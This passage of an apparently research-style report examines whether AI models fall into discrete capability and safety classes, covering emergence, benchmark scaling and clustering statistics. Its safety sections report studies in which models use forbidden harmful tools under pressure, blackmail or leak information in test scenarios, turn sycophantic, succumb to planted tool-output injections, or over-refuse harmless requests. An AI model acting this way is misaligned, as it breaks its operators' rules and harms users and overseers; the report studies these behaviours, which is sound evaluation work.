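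Models can also notice a failure and try again. If a model gets a second try at each step, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. Successes may also cluster in the same attempts. If a model finds a perfect plan in half its attempts, and in the other half each step works 90% of the time, its average success rate per step is 95%. But it completes 52% of its attempts, not the 19% in the table for that rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent either, though their formula still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. For the network attack, the formula explains why the completion rate can rise steeply, but it can't reliably predict that rate.

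### Jumps that remain under finer measures

Some jumps remain when tests are scored with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data. They compared the models' test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were the multiple-choice exam MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. The loss predicted the score regardless of model size.

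Du and colleagues also found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but a better Brier score does not always mean more knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing about the answer has an average score of 1.5 if it guesses at random with complete confidence, and 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth Brier curves are therefore weaker evidence of smoothly growing skill than they first appear.

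*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that must recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes acquired these recall abilities at about the same loss, except for the smallest model in one comparison.

A threshold that several tests share is a better candidate for a class boundary than a jump on one test, because crossing it changes several abilities at once. But Du and colleagues found a change in slope rather than a jump, and models can lie anywhere on the slope beyond the threshold. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their training data and their way of splitting text into tokens. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) shows how much such details can affect a result. In one comparison of two training datasets, the text used to measure the loss determined which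 dataset seemed to give better results.

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 followed five irregular patterns. Sudden breakthroughs were one, and the others included scores that fell, scores that rose and then fell, and scores with no trend. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's set-up but followed a clean trend in another's.

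The clearest evidence of real jumps comes from models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, the proportion of successful models rose gradually. If that proportion rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size, as is usual, will quite often see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the larger size unlocked the skill.

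The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. No model succeeded below a minimum size, and a group of successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. Successful models were a majority only at larger sizes.

A similar split appeared in the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies, reset the last layer of each to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The gap was statistically clear, but it mostly reflected whether copies had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, not how much they knew. Copies of a model three times as large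 all scored near or above the level of guessing.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when such a skill appears. It compares ten random seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of small open models with many saved checkpoints. In one task, the model continues a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next, at a different point in training for each seed. All the models of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

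The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the rise into the one just before it. This alone gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance, so the jump reflects a change in how the model works as well as how researchers score it. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run, so "sudden" here means within less than 1% of training.

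These jumps are real, but each concerns one narrow skill in a small model. If a model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, its overall ability will rise almost smoothly. Models would form discrete classes only if many skills jumped together. In the Qwen experiment, the 80 copies split on MMLU, but their training losses formed a single smooth hump, which suggests that many skills did not jump together. Nobody has run the same experiment on the largest models, since training hundreds of them would cost far too much.

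### A steady index and sudden benchmarks

The general capability of leading models has risen fairly steadily, while some benchmarks have gone from almost unsolved to almost solved in about a year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before.

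QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version with slightly fewer problems. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

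Steady growth on the index can produce such rises when the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to a benchmark is steep. For example, a hypothetical benchmark could have a difficulty of 158 and a slope of 0.4 per index point.

| Model's ECI | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 150 | 4% |
| 154 | 17% |
| 158 | 50% |
| 162 | 83% |
| 167 | 97% |

The leading models took 13 months to cover this range, and the invented scores are close to what happened on FrontierMath. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. If the index continued to grow by about 15 points a year, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in that time would require a slope roughly twice as steep. The games may separate models very sharply, or models may have improved faster at such games than in general.

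However, a smooth index is not independent evidence that capability grows smoothly. A steep but smooth curve can fit a jump in the skill that one benchmark tests, and averaging over many benchmarks can hide a jump in any single skill, including a dangerous one.

### How much depends on the scale

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals like those of the Celsius scale, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. If three people score 6, 4 and 3 out of 10 on a mathematics test, the first is probably the best mathematician, but we can't conclude from the scores that the gap in ability between the first and second is twice the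 gap between the second and third.

The S-shaped curve determines the intervals on the ECI. On a benchmark of standard slope, an improvement from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and one from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the benchmark data equally well but would give different intervals. He also doubts that the faster growth since 2024 is entirely real. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration, though he calls this evidence far from conclusive.

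Whether an advance looks like a jump can also depend on the scale. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all previous AI progress on this measure put together, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, which is much less remarkable.

Lewis accepts that changing the scale mostly preserves the order of models, and that people can roughly rank very large gaps. But his argument undermines the use of score spacing as evidence about classes. With a short list of models, stretching or squeezing the scale can make any gap look wide or narrow, so spacing alone can neither prove nor disprove a jump. This also weakens the evidence from Ho and colleagues' 17 models, where the lack of wide gaps depends partly on the choice of curve.

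Evidence from many training runs depends less on the choice of scale. If hundreds of runs leave the middle of the range almost empty, it stays almost empty on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, because changing the scale doesn't add models there. A different scale could still make the gap look narrower.

Some differences do not depend on spacing. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models followed the correct English rule every time, while some always followed a simpler, wrong one. These models work differently, and no choice of scale can remove that difference. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently.

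Lewis's argument also doesn't apply to quantities that matter in themselves, such as the number of completed attacks. In the 32-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% can be described as a gain of eight percentage points or a fivefold cut in failures, and the data don't determine which description better reflects the growth in skill. A defender can know that completed attacks have risen from 3 to 52 per hundred attempts without settling that question.

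## Is safety one property, and does it follow capability?

Capability scores mostly rise together, so one general factor can summarize many benchmarks. Among the models researchers have tested, safety scores don't rise together in this way, and they don't consistently rise with capability. These models therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from dangerous to safe, and a class of very capable models is not necessarily a class of safe ones. The evidence that safety has several parts is fairly strong, but the evidence on how those parts relate to capability comes mostly from small samples.

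### Estimating a model's readiness to refuse

The usual score on a safety benchmark is the share of safe responses, which gives every prompt the same weight. Item response theory also estimates how much each prompt reveals about a model. In its two-parameter version, the chance that model $m$ gives the safe response to prompt $j$ follows the same curve as for exam questions:

$$P = \sigma(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)).$$

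Here $\theta_m$ is the model's level of whatever trait raises its benchmark score, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests. The prompt's difficulty is $b_j$, and its discrimination is the steepness $a_j$.

Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, both with a discrimination of 2. One asks outright how to build a bomb and has a difficulty of −1. The other hides the question in a film script and has a difficulty of 1. A model at $\theta = 0$ refuses the first with a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and the second with a probability of $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%.

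In practice, we estimate a model's position from its responses. If a model refuses the blunt prompt but complies with the disguised one, position 0 fits better than 1 or −1. The probability of that result is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78, at position 0, but only 0.49 at 1 (0.98 × 0.50) and at −1 (0.50 × 0.98). A prompt with low discrimination would add little to this estimate, because models at different positions would respond to it similarly. If the disguised prompt had a discrimination of 0.2, for example, models at 0 and 1 would refuse it 45% and 50% of the time.

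*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) fitted this formula to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with about 5,000 usable prompts. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC tests how it handles health requests whose harm depends on context, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. Within every benchmark, the prompts' discriminations differed by a factor of about ten, so a plain percentage gives equal weight to informative prompts and nearly useless ones.

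Discrimination is hard to estimate from fewer than 200 models. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added assumptions that pull extreme values back, and checked them by splitting the models into two halves and fitting each separately. On AdvBench, one of the refusal benchmarks, the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half kept 68% of their discrimination in the other, compared with 28% without the added assumptions.

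### Refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm

The fits gave each model one position per benchmark, and the team applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and reproduced the correlations between benchmarks poorly. It scored 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit, where researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variation, and three explained 77%. For capability, by contrast, Haznitrama and colleagues explained 75% of the variation with one factor.

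The evidence that one factor is not enough is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. Three factors met the usual standard on another index of fit and two did not, but even with three the misfit did not fall below 0.06. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed individual prompts, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for left-out models, and adding a third improved them about half as much. They treat only "at least two" as a robust finding.

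They call one factor refusal strictness. Models rank almost the same on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. Both tests correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

A second factor, truthfulness, links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01, so how readily a model refuses does not predict how truthful it is. The grouping is odd, though, because Do-Not-Answer was designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors only summarize which benchmarks group together.

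The third factor, contextual harm, links AdvBench with Health-ORSC and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. It is the least reliable factor because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scoring relies on matching text strings, while the others use trained models as judges. The link between the two may therefore come partly from their scoring method.

When a developer trains a model to refuse more, the model turns down more harmful requests but also more harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The best level of refusal is therefore somewhere in the middle, as with risk-taking, a propensity that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues described with an upper and a lower limit. No single benchmark shows this, because each one gives higher scores either only for refusing more or only for refusing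 less.

An average of several benchmarks can depend on how many tests of each kind it includes. Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 55% and answers 90%. With one test of each kind, the lenient model averages 72.5% and the strict model 67.5%. If a second test of harmful requests is added and gives the same results, the strict model averages 77% and the lenient model 67%. A single safety score therefore includes a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately.

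A model that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones would score perfectly on both kinds of test, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. A correlation of −0.7 means that scores on one kind of test account for about half of the variation in scores on the other. The rest could partly reflect differences in how well equally strict models tell the two kinds of request apart.

### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

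In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of safety scores with general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and took each model's value on the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variation, as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer.

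For comparison, they note that pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability hardly measures anything separate from it. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Chooses the truth over common misconceptions | 0.81 |
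| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstands prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking moves in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

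Calibration illustrates how a safety score can turn into a capability score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% confident in each answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both know their limits perfectly. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so the two models score

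$$0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

The more accurate model has a much better (lower) Brier score, but it is not better calibrated. Across the chat models, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe. Its strong negative correlation with capability (−0.88) therefore means only that models which know more in general also know more about biological weapons. It doesn't measure whether they would share that knowledge.

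Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge may correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what models tend to do may not. They insist that researchers measure the correlation for each new benchmark, because predictions based on plausible arguments had often been wrong. They tested the models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and recommend repeating the measurement as training methods change.

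### Knowing the rule and keeping it

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or changing files. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces. Each task came with a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The instructions said that either tool would complete the task and warned of the harm the forbidden one would do, such as breaching a system's security.

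Sehwag and colleagues rigged the permitted tool to fail every time, with an error message about a fault in the system behind it. They then sent the model up to 12 messages of rising pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to replace it. On average, models used the forbidden tool at least once in 19% of scenarios without pressure and 47% with it. Under pressure, the share ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

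How well a model behaved without pressure was a poor predictor of how it behaved under pressure. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.6% and 3.7% of scenarios, respectively. Under pressure, those rates rose to 12% and 78%.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, over 99% of the answers were no, so lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. A test of knowledge of the rules would have given all the models nearly full marks. The models also used the forbidden tool more often when its name sounded harmless. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 16% of scenarios when the name signaled danger and in 59% when the name was bland, even though the warnings were the same.

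Sehwag and colleagues tested whether more capable models behaved better by comparing these results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correlation was about 0.10. They describe it once as propensity for harm rising with the rating and once as safety rising with it, but the direction matters little for a correlation this small. With 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result rules out a very tight link between capability and restraint under pressure, but not a moderate one.

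The absolute rates also come from an extreme situation in which honest methods never work and somebody keeps demanding results, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would misuse a tool in ordinary work.

### Three tests, three rankings

If safety were a single property, different tests of agent safety should rank models in roughly the same order. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* by running four published benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, so the comparison uses the other three.

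On R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions an attacker has planted in the output of its tools. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that take several steps. Eighteen models had results on all three tests, and these five include the best and worst on each.

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognized | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
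|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best score on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge, where it labels nearly every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may reflect poor tool use rather than restraint, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. On InjecAgent, the model produced valid output for only 39% of the prompts, the lowest share of all 22 models.

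The benchmarks test different behaviors, so their differing results don't make any of them wrong. But a developer who picks a model by its score on one benchmark can't assume it would also have ranked first on another.

Even a single benchmark can give several answers about capability. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

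$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues compared models' R-Judge scores with their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71. A program that gives every record the same label scores only 0.5 on that measure. The share of harmless records recognized correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were clearly better at telling safe records from unsafe ones, but not clearly better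 at avoiding false alarms.

The team also compared capability with behavior outside the four benchmarks, using a capability score that combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among the original models, more capable ones tended to succeed more often at simulated customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behave less safely in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

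When the team expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, the correlation between capability and safety in these scenarios weakened from −0.44 to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

### What small samples and single runs allow one to conclude

An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks disappeared when Wang and colleagues included more models. The correlation between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. The correlation between recognizing harmless records and MMLU scores also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

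Such swings are normal in small samples. If the models were independent random draws, a correlation of −0.64 among seven would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.94 and 0.22. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of their 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, even though the correlation for all 18 is almost exactly zero.

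By the same calculation, the value of 0.02 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.48. Models from one developer resemble one another, so 18 models contain less information than 18 independent draws. Leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to 0.39. The evidence for a trade-off therefore disappears in the larger sample, but the two scores could still be related.

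The same caution applies to the weakening from −0.44 to −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes no change. Before collecting the last models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation would be between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate was in that range, but its interval still included −0.44. The 19 added models alone gave 0.07, so a strong negative correlation looks less likely than it did, but nobody has established that the correlation has weakened.

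Small samples also make it easy to miss real links. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.4. Wang and colleagues found no link between any of the three safety scores and success at the customer-service tasks after allowing for capability, but this is weak evidence that no link exists.

Each model also took each test only once. The choice of prompts seems to matter little on most of the tests, because scores from one random half of the prompts agree closely with scores from the other half. But this check doesn't measure how much a score would change if the same model took the whole test again, or if the company serving it changed something between runs.

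Measurement error of this kind usually pulls correlations toward zero, so it could hide a link with capability. The blackmail and leaking scenarios are the least consistent of the tests, with an estimated reliability of 0.70, where 1 would mean no error. The standard correction divides the correlation of −0.16 by the square root of the reliability, giving about −0.19. The link therefore still looks weak after correcting for inconsistency between the scenarios, though variation between runs could add more error.

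A few models are enough to show that AgentHarm and R-Judge can't stand in for each other, and the table contains several whose order clearly differs between the two benchmarks. Claims about how safety and capability relate in general need many more models than anyone has yet put through these agent tests.

### Judgement and restraint

The findings conflict much less if we sort the tests by what they measure. Scores mostly rise with capability when a model has to recognize what is true, morally relevant or dangerous, as in ETHICS, TruthfulQA and R-Judge (measured by balanced accuracy). These tests have right answers, and a model that knows and reasons more will find more of them.

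The correlation between capability and safety is weaker, and varies from test to test, when safety requires a model to refrain from something it could do. On jailbreak tests, it was slightly negative among 2024 models and slightly positive in the newer, larger sample. On PropensityBench, it was close to zero.

Some tests can also count inability as safety, which lowers the correlation. WMDP does so by design, and AgentHarm may do so for weak models, because their failed attempts count in their favor.

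Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factor analysis of 134 models also fits this division. In it, TruthfulQA scores, which track capability in Ren and colleagues' data, are nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. But the two results support each other only loosely, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not measure capability and scored free-form answers, while Ren and colleagues used multiple choice.

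Restraint is probably not a single property either. Wang and colleagues found that, after allowing for capability, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks but at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model helps a user who asks for something harmful. In the blackmail scenarios, the model takes a harmful step that no user asked for. The 0.72 comes from 19 models and has a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

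Sycophancy is an exception to this scheme because it is a tendency rather than a kind of knowledge, yet it still follows capability closely. More capable models were more sycophantic almost as consistently as they scored higher on ETHICS. The correlation was nearly the same in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so that training is unlikely to be the main cause.

In the experiment with tool names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool almost four times as often when it had a bland name. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so capability alone does not determine restraint. The near-unanimous answers about what was forbidden also show that models can know a rule and break it.

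The claim that developers' training choices account for most of the differences in restraint is an inference, based mainly on the finding that models of similar capability differ by developer. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers with at least three models each, after adjusting for capability. Their effect size is about 0 if a model's developer has no bearing on its safety rank and approaches 1 if the developer determines it. It was 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for jailbreaks, and leaving out any one developer did not bring it near zero.

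These figures describe one collection of models and do not identify a cause. Developers differ in their data, model sizes and methods as well as in their safety training. MMLU and GPQA also measure knowledge, not skill with tools. A direct test would be to train several copies of one base model, varying only the safety training, and measure each copy's capability and restraint.

In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, o3-mini behaved safely in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Their capability scores were nearly the same, so sorting models by capability alone would have put all three in one class.

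## How can real groups be told from a continuum cut into pieces?

Capability scores alone don't sort models by how safely they behave, but groups might still appear in profiles that combine capability and restraint. Most programs that search for such groups will find some even if none exist. Real groups can also overlap so much that a plot of the scores shows a single hump. A test for classes therefore has to guard against both finding false groups and missing real ones.

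### Clusters where there are none

The popular method k-means sorts data points into a number of groups that the analyst chooses in advance. It places that many centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. An analyst who asks for three groups will get three, even if the data contain no real groups.

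Suppose many points are spread evenly along a line of length $L$. Their variance is $L^2/12$. With three groups, k-means cuts the line into three equal pieces, each with a variance of $(L/3)^2/12$, which is one ninth of the total. The groups therefore "explain" 89% of the variance, although the line has no gaps. Five groups would explain 96%.

In *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing*, Haase, Mendling and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the work of eleven models on ten office tasks, then ran k-means on the ratings with three groups specified. This put GPT-4o in a group by itself, six models in a "competent" group and four in a "limited but safe" one. The groups explained 88% of the variance in usefulness, but cutting eleven evenly spaced points into groups of four, four and three would explain 89%.

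The significance test can't tell real groups from a divided continuum either. It compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. That ratio was 28.0 for usefulness, and it would be higher, 32.7, for the eleven evenly spaced points. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm itself maximizes the separation, but they still call the result strong evidence of meaningful differences.

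The middle and lower groups are only 0.10 apart in usefulness, with Gemma-3 at 8.60 and Llama-3.3 at 8.50. The gap between Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-Nemo, both in the lower group, is twice as wide. GPT-4o scored 0.60 above the next model, but it gave the ratings itself. The team found no sign that it favored its own work more than two other raters did, though the three raters agreed poorly with one another. The grouping is not evidence of three classes, though it may still help an office choose a model.

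### Groups that hide in a single hump

Suppose two groups of models are the same size, and each group's coding scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. If the averages are 45 and 60, the combined scores form one hump around 52.5. Two humps appear only when the averages are more than 20 points, or two standard deviations, apart.

To see why, measure scores in standard deviations from the midpoint, so that the group averages lie at $-d$ and $d$. With $\varphi$ as the bell curve, the combined curve and its curvature at the midpoint are

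$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\varphi(x-d)+\varphi(x+d)\right], \qquad f''(0) = (d^2-1)\,\varphi(d).$$

The midpoint is a peak if $d$ is less than 1, because the curvature there is negative, and a valley if $d$ is more than 1. Even when the averages are three standard deviations apart, the valley is about 64% as high as the humps, so a plot of 30 models could easily fail to show it.

Combining several scores can reveal groups that no single benchmark shows. Suppose the groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of four tests, and the four scores are uncorrelated within each group. The average of the four scores then has half the spread of a single score within each group, so the groups are three standard deviations apart on that average.

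### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how much closer a point is to its own group than to the nearest other group. For point $i$,

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))},$$

where $a(i)$ is the average distance to the other members of its own group and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the point is well inside its group, and a value near 0 means it lies on a boundary.

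For example, in the continuum version of the six invented models from the start of this report, models A to F have software scores of 20, 32, 44, 56, 68 and 80, with a line drawn at 50. Model C, at 44, is on average 18 points from A and B and 24 points from D, E and F, so its silhouette is (24 − 18)/24 = 0.25. The average silhouette for all six models is 0.51, compared with 0.95 in the version with a real gap.

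A silhouette score of 0.5 can come from a continuum. Cutting a very large number of evenly spaced points along a line in half gives an average of about 0.63. The score is also undefined for a single group, so it can compare three clusters with four, but it can't compare either with having no clusters. It becomes useful when the analyst also computes it for simulated continuous data and checks whether the real data score clearly higher.

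Getting the same grouping every time doesn't prove that the groups are real either. *JE-IRT* (2025) sorted benchmark questions, not models, into between 37 and 87 clusters. The results barely changed across ten random starts, but the silhouette scores were low throughout, which suggests that the questions don't fall into sharply separate groups.

### Counting humps

The dip test checks whether scores have more than one hump, without needing the models to be grouped first. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of models that score at or below each value. This curve is steep where there are many models and flat where there is a gap. If the scores have one hump, the curve gets steeper up to the hump and flatter after it, while two humps make it steep, then flat, then steep again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the real curve and the closest curve that scores with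 one hump could produce. For two tight groups of equal size, it approaches its maximum of 0.25. Analysts compare the dip with those of random samples of the same size, drawn from a distribution with no second hump.

*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) applies the test to the members of two clusters to see whether a continuum joins them. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein, 2016) extends it to profiles with many scores by testing the distances between all pairs of points. Separate groups produce many short distances and many long ones, so the distribution of distances has two humps. In simulations with three neighboring groups of 50 points each, the test detected the structure in 99.7% of 1,000 datasets. It gave almost no false alarms when all the points came from one bell-shaped cloud.

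Those datasets had 150 unrelated points, which is more than most comparisons of AI models can include. Counting pairs of models makes the sample look larger than it is. Twenty models have 190 distances between them, but each model contributes to 19 of those distances. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) warns against treating 190 such pairs as 190 independent observations.

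The number of humps also depends on the scale. Suppose the capabilities of 1,000 models are evenly spread from 4 units below a benchmark's difficulty to 4 units above it, and an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 converts capability to score. Then 225 models score below 10% and 225 score above 90%, but only about 100 score between 40% and 60%. A dip test on these scores would correctly detect two humps, although the models' capabilities form a continuum. Two humps in raw benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence of classes.

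### Latent classes or a latent trait

Another approach is to fit two rival explanations to the same results. A latent-trait model, such as item response theory, gives every AI model a position on a continuous scale. A latent-class model instead assumes a few classes, each with its own chance of passing each test. If $\pi_k$ is the share of models in class $k$ and $p_{jk}$ is the chance that a member of that class passes test $j$, the probability of a set of results $x$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is

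$$P(x) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j p_{jk}^{\,x_j}(1-p_{jk})^{1-x_j}.$$

The latent-trait version replaces the sum over classes with an average over all positions on the scale.

Adding classes always improves the fit, so analysts penalize complexity, commonly by choosing the number of classes with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is $q\ln n - 2\ln \mathcal{L}$, where $q$ is the number of quantities to estimate, $n$ is the number of AI models and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best fit. With 150 models and ten tests, each new class adds 11 quantities, which raises the penalty by about 55 points, so the class is worth including only if it raises $2\ln \mathcal{L}$ by more than that.

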